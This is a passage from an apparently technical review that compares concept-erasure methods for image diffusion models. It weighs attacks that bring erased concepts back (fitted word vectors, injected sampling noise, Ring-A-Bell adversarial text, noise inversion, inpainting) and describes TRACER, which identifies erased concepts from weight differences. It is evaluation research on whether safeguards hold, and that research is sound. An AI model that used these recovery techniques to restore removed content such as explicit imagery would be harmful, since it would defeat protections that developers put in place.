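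The results for tench and explicit content are harder to dismiss, and they count against the idea that a fitted word can teach any concept to any model. But they don't show that STEREO removed the concepts. Its training targets this kind of attack, and it could succeed either by destroying the model's knowledge of tench or by changing how the model responds to any text input that would otherwise produce one.

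Lu and colleagues ran the widest such comparison, on seven kinds of erased model. One was RECE, which makes repeated closed-form edits to remove embeddings that could bring the concept back. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles. In the two "finished" columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model ran the rest.

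| Erasure method | Named | Free vector | Few tokens | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
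| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The seven methods rank in almost exactly the opposite order on resistance to the free vector and on how well their models still draw unrelated concepts, so general damage to the models could explain much of the pattern.

The free vector worked twice as often on ESD-x as on the other version of ESD. General drawing ability can't explain this gap, because the two versions draw unrelated concepts about equally well. If the vector were teaching the concept to a generally capable model, we would expect similar results on both. The gap suggests that success depends on what the edit did to that particular concept.

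### Probes that supply no pictures

The last column of the table is some of the best evidence for recovery, because the probe behind it contains no example pictures and fits nothing to any. Lu and colleagues prompted the erased model with the concept's name and added fresh random noise after every sampling step:

$$\tilde z_{t-1} = (\tilde z_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha\,\epsilon_D$ is what an ordinary step removes, $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\eta$ sets its amount. They reasoned that if an edit only steers the sampler away from churches, the added noise will sometimes push it back towards them. For each prompt they made 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one scored closest to the concept by CLIP.

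Random noise contains no information about churches, and choosing one picture out of 24 adds less than 5 bits. The attack therefore supplies almost no information, yet the concept came back in 22% to 31% of cases for UCE and the two versions of ESD. Lu and colleagues also report that standard samplers with an ordinary amount of randomness brought concepts back 13% to 21% of the time on the same three kinds of model, whereas the usual deterministic sampler almost never did.

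A control would still help, because a generator never trained on churches might draw other grand buildings when prompted for a church, and the best of 24 pictures could be misclassified as one. That seems much less likely for a French horn or a tench. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that extra noise can recover an erased concept, but the proof assumes that some trace of the concept persists, so it can't show that one does.

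ESD-u did almost as badly as ESD-x on this probe, although it had resisted the free vector much better. It may have kept about as much of the erased concepts as ESD-x but made them harder to reach through a fitted word. In individual cases, extra noise also brought back a church in models erased with gradient ascent and with STEREO, after the free vector and the few-token attack had both failed with the same prompt and starting noise.

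*M-ErasureBench* reports results for Ring-A-Bell, another attack that doesn't use pictures. Ring-A-Bell compares prompts that contain a concept with prompts that don't, then searches for text that expresses that difference. The benchmark erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and used an object detector to check whether they reappeared.

| Model | Concept named (%) | Adversarial text (%) |
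|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 |

The text encoder can supply the meaning of "airplane" but not the visual information the denoiser needs to draw one, so ESD's rise to 66.7% is good evidence that its models still contained information about how the erased objects look. Receler trains against adversarial prompts, and its figure didn't rise, so its defence works against Ring-A-Bell. However, the detector still found the erased object in about one picture in seven, the same rate as when the prompt named the object.

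### Probes that supply most of the picture

*M-ErasureBench* also reports that, when the tester has the erased model's weights and uses an empty prompt, concepts erased by methods without adversarial training reappear more than 90% of the time. The benchmark uses empty prompts in its noise-inversion tests, so the figure most likely describes those tests and not fitted words. If so, it has the same weakness as other noise-inversion results, which is that the starting noise can hold the whole picture.

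The benchmark's own defence, IRECE, hints at how much information about the erased object was in the inverted noise. Partway through sampling, IRECE uses the original model's attention to find the region of the latent where the object is forming and replaces it with random noise. The erased model then continues sampling. This reduced the reappearance rate by up to 40% in the hardest noise-inversion test. Apparently much of the airplane was in the latent, and the erased model didn't redraw it once it was removed. But a model that can still generate airplanes may also fill the gap with sky, so the original model should go through the same procedure for comparison.

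In the tests reported in the "finished" columns of Lu and colleagues' table, the erased model is given less of the picture to start from. Models erased with UCE completed the concept 62.1% of the time after the original model had done the first 10 steps, compared with 78.0% when the original did all 50. The rate for STEREO rose from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10, while the rate for gradient ascent stayed at 3.2% after 10.

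Such a low figure could mean that the model no longer knows the concept, or that it still knows something about it. A model never trained on churches might well finish a half-drawn one by sharpening the walls and tower already there. If the model erased with gradient ascent does worse than that, it must be steering away from churches, which requires some information about what they look like. Lu and colleagues have no figure for a model never trained on the concept, so we can't tell whether the erased model does worse.

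Their inpainting test is the least informative. They covered the centre of each picture with a white square and had the erased models fill it in. A classifier then recognized the concept 61.7% to 69.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, and the square covered only about 19% of it, so the classifier could often have recognized a church from the uncovered part. The CLIP scores are more useful because they were calculated for the filled square alone. They were 29.5 for the original model and between 22.7 and 26.9 for the erased ones.

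The task-vector model had resisted the free vector, but it filled in a recognizable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. It may simply have extended the swirls from the edge of the square.

### Avoidance and destruction

In another test of whether a method avoids a concept or destroys it, Lu and colleagues erased concepts at increasing strengths, generated 25 pictures per concept at each strength, and used CLIP to measure how much the pictures differed from the original model's. This test doesn't try to bring the concept back.

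They expected a model that can no longer draw a church to draw the nearest thing it can instead. A model that has only lost the guidance towards churches should produce more varied pictures, much as it would without a prompt. In line with this, models erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent replacement, while those erased with the two versions of ESD produced varied pictures.

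Based on this and the other probes, Lu and colleagues class ESD and UCE as avoiding methods and gradient ascent as a destroying one. The task-vector method and STEREO are harder to classify, because they resisted the fitted vector but the concept came back in at least one of the tests that supply part of a picture. Lu and colleagues recommend using several kinds of test, since textual inversion was the strongest overall but missed concepts that others found.

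If a model consistently draws something else in place of an erased concept, that is weak evidence that its knowledge of the concept was destroyed, as they partly acknowledge. In the study by Pham and colleagues, the Ablating Concepts models learned to draw kangaroos in place of every erased object, but the training only had to change how the models responded to the object's name.

### Why an attack fails

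An attack may fail for at least four reasons. The edit may have removed the knowledge, blocked the route from text to picture, or damaged the generator, or the search may have missed an input that works.

Negative prompting shows how a blocked route can defeat even a perfect fitted word. With the forbidden name $c$ in place of the empty prompt, the guided prediction for a fitted word $v_*$ is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, v_*, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big)$$

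If the word is an exact synonym for the forbidden name, the two predictions in the bracket cancel, and the sampler gets no extra push towards the concept. It then has only the model's plain prediction to follow, which produces the concept much less reliably. This is probably why plain textual inversion failed here in tests by Pham and colleagues.

Pham and colleagues attribute their own failures to general damage. However, their example pictures come from a prompt for a painting in Van Gogh's style, the erased concept, so the visible flaws in them might appear only when a prompt touches on Van Gogh.

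Some of the low scores on UCE are most likely due to the attack missing a solution that exists. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, the fitted word brought back French horns almost every time but golf balls and tench only about a fifth of the time. It seems unlikely that such a small edit removed golf balls thoroughly while leaving French horns intact, or that it ruined the generator. Running the same attack on the original model would show whether golf balls are just hard to capture in a fitted word. Pham and colleagues don't report that baseline for each object, and Lu and colleagues don't report a score for textual inversion on the original model.

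Three further measurements would help tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Fit a word to an unrelated new concept | Finish a half-drawn picture with an empty prompt | Search longer, from more starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Works | Does no better than a never-trained model | Still fails |
| Text route blocked | Works | Concept returns | Still fails |
| Generator damaged | Works badly | Other concepts come out badly too | Still fails |
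| Search missed a solution | Usually works | Concept returns | Concept may return |

An edit can do several of these things at once, so real results will be less clear-cut. The empty prompt matters because a blocked text route could otherwise steer the half-generated image away from the concept.

Lu and colleagues describe something close to the test in the first column. They fitted a word to the replacement that an erased model draws, did the same on the original model, and compared the pictures, but they don't report the scores. Results for the gradient-ascent and STEREO models would have been especially useful for showing whether those models can still learn from a fitted word.

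The evidence on STEREO points to more than one cause. Damage to the model probably plays a part, since STEREO draws unrelated concepts worse than most of the other methods do. Xiang and colleagues argue that STEREO mainly made concepts harder to reach through text, because noise inversion still reproduced tench 66% of the time. When they tried to bring back three celebrities, every text attack failed on STEREO, but their noise-inversion attack, TINA+, succeeded 94%, 46% and 64% of the time, compared with 96%, 98% and 94% on ESD.

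If the starting noise alone determined the faces, two equally good denoisers should reproduce them about equally well. The drop for two of the three faces therefore suggests that STEREO changed something in the denoiser as well as in the text route. Testing other people's faces on the same models would show whether the change was specific to the erased person.

ReCARE is the best candidate for real removal because it resists fitted vectors and still draws everyday scenes well. But its training also targets fitted vectors, so it may only have blocked the route from text to the concept. A good next test would be to have the model finish half-drawn images of tench with an empty prompt.

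### Naming the erased concept from the weights

Even a model that can no longer draw a concept may reveal which concept its developers erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with TRACER, a method that identifies erased concepts by comparing the erased model's weights with the original's, without generating any images.

For each edited matrix, TRACER takes the difference $\Delta W = W' - W$ and computes $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$. It adds up these products, after some reweighting, into a matrix $G$ that records which input directions the edit affected. It then encodes every word in a large vocabulary, reduces what the words have in common, and looks for a set of words $S$ that accounts for as much of $G$ as possible:

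$$\phi(S) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the directions of the chosen words. TRACER adds one word at a time and stops when no remaining word stands out clearly from the others.

UCE again shows why this works. Its edit for a single name is $\Delta W = ua^{\top}$, so

$$\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W = \lVert u\rVert^2\,aa^{\top}$$

Solving UCE's equations gives $a = A^{-1}c$, where $c$ is the encoded name and $A$ is a matrix built from that name and the names of the concepts to keep. The direction $a$ therefore depends closely on the erased name. The vector $u$ describes how the edit changes the name's effect on the picture, but the product keeps only the length of $u$, so TRACER recovers the name without any information about the concept's appearance.

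Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on objects, using a vocabulary of 1,000 class names, and counted a result as correct only if it matched the exact set of erased objects. When one object had been erased, TRACER was correct every time for all twelve erasure methods they tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including UCE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn. Its accuracy fell to 94% for ESD with five erased objects. Comparing images from before and after the erasure worked much less well. On ESD, this comparison identified 82% of single objects and only 16.2% of the objects in sets of five, even when given the number of erased objects.

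These traces contain information specific to the concept, but the erased model may still be unable to draw it. Picking one name out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and TRACER can find those bits only by comparing the erased model with the original. TRACER also did equally well on UCE and STEREO, although a fitted word brings concepts back far more often on UCE. An edit that destroyed a model's knowledge of churches could leave an equally clear trace.

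A model retrained from scratch without churches would probably leave no such trace, because its weights would differ from the original's almost everywhere. Exact unlearning takes such a retrained model as its target, so an edited model fails that standard if the word "church" can be recovered from it, even if no input could make it draw a church.
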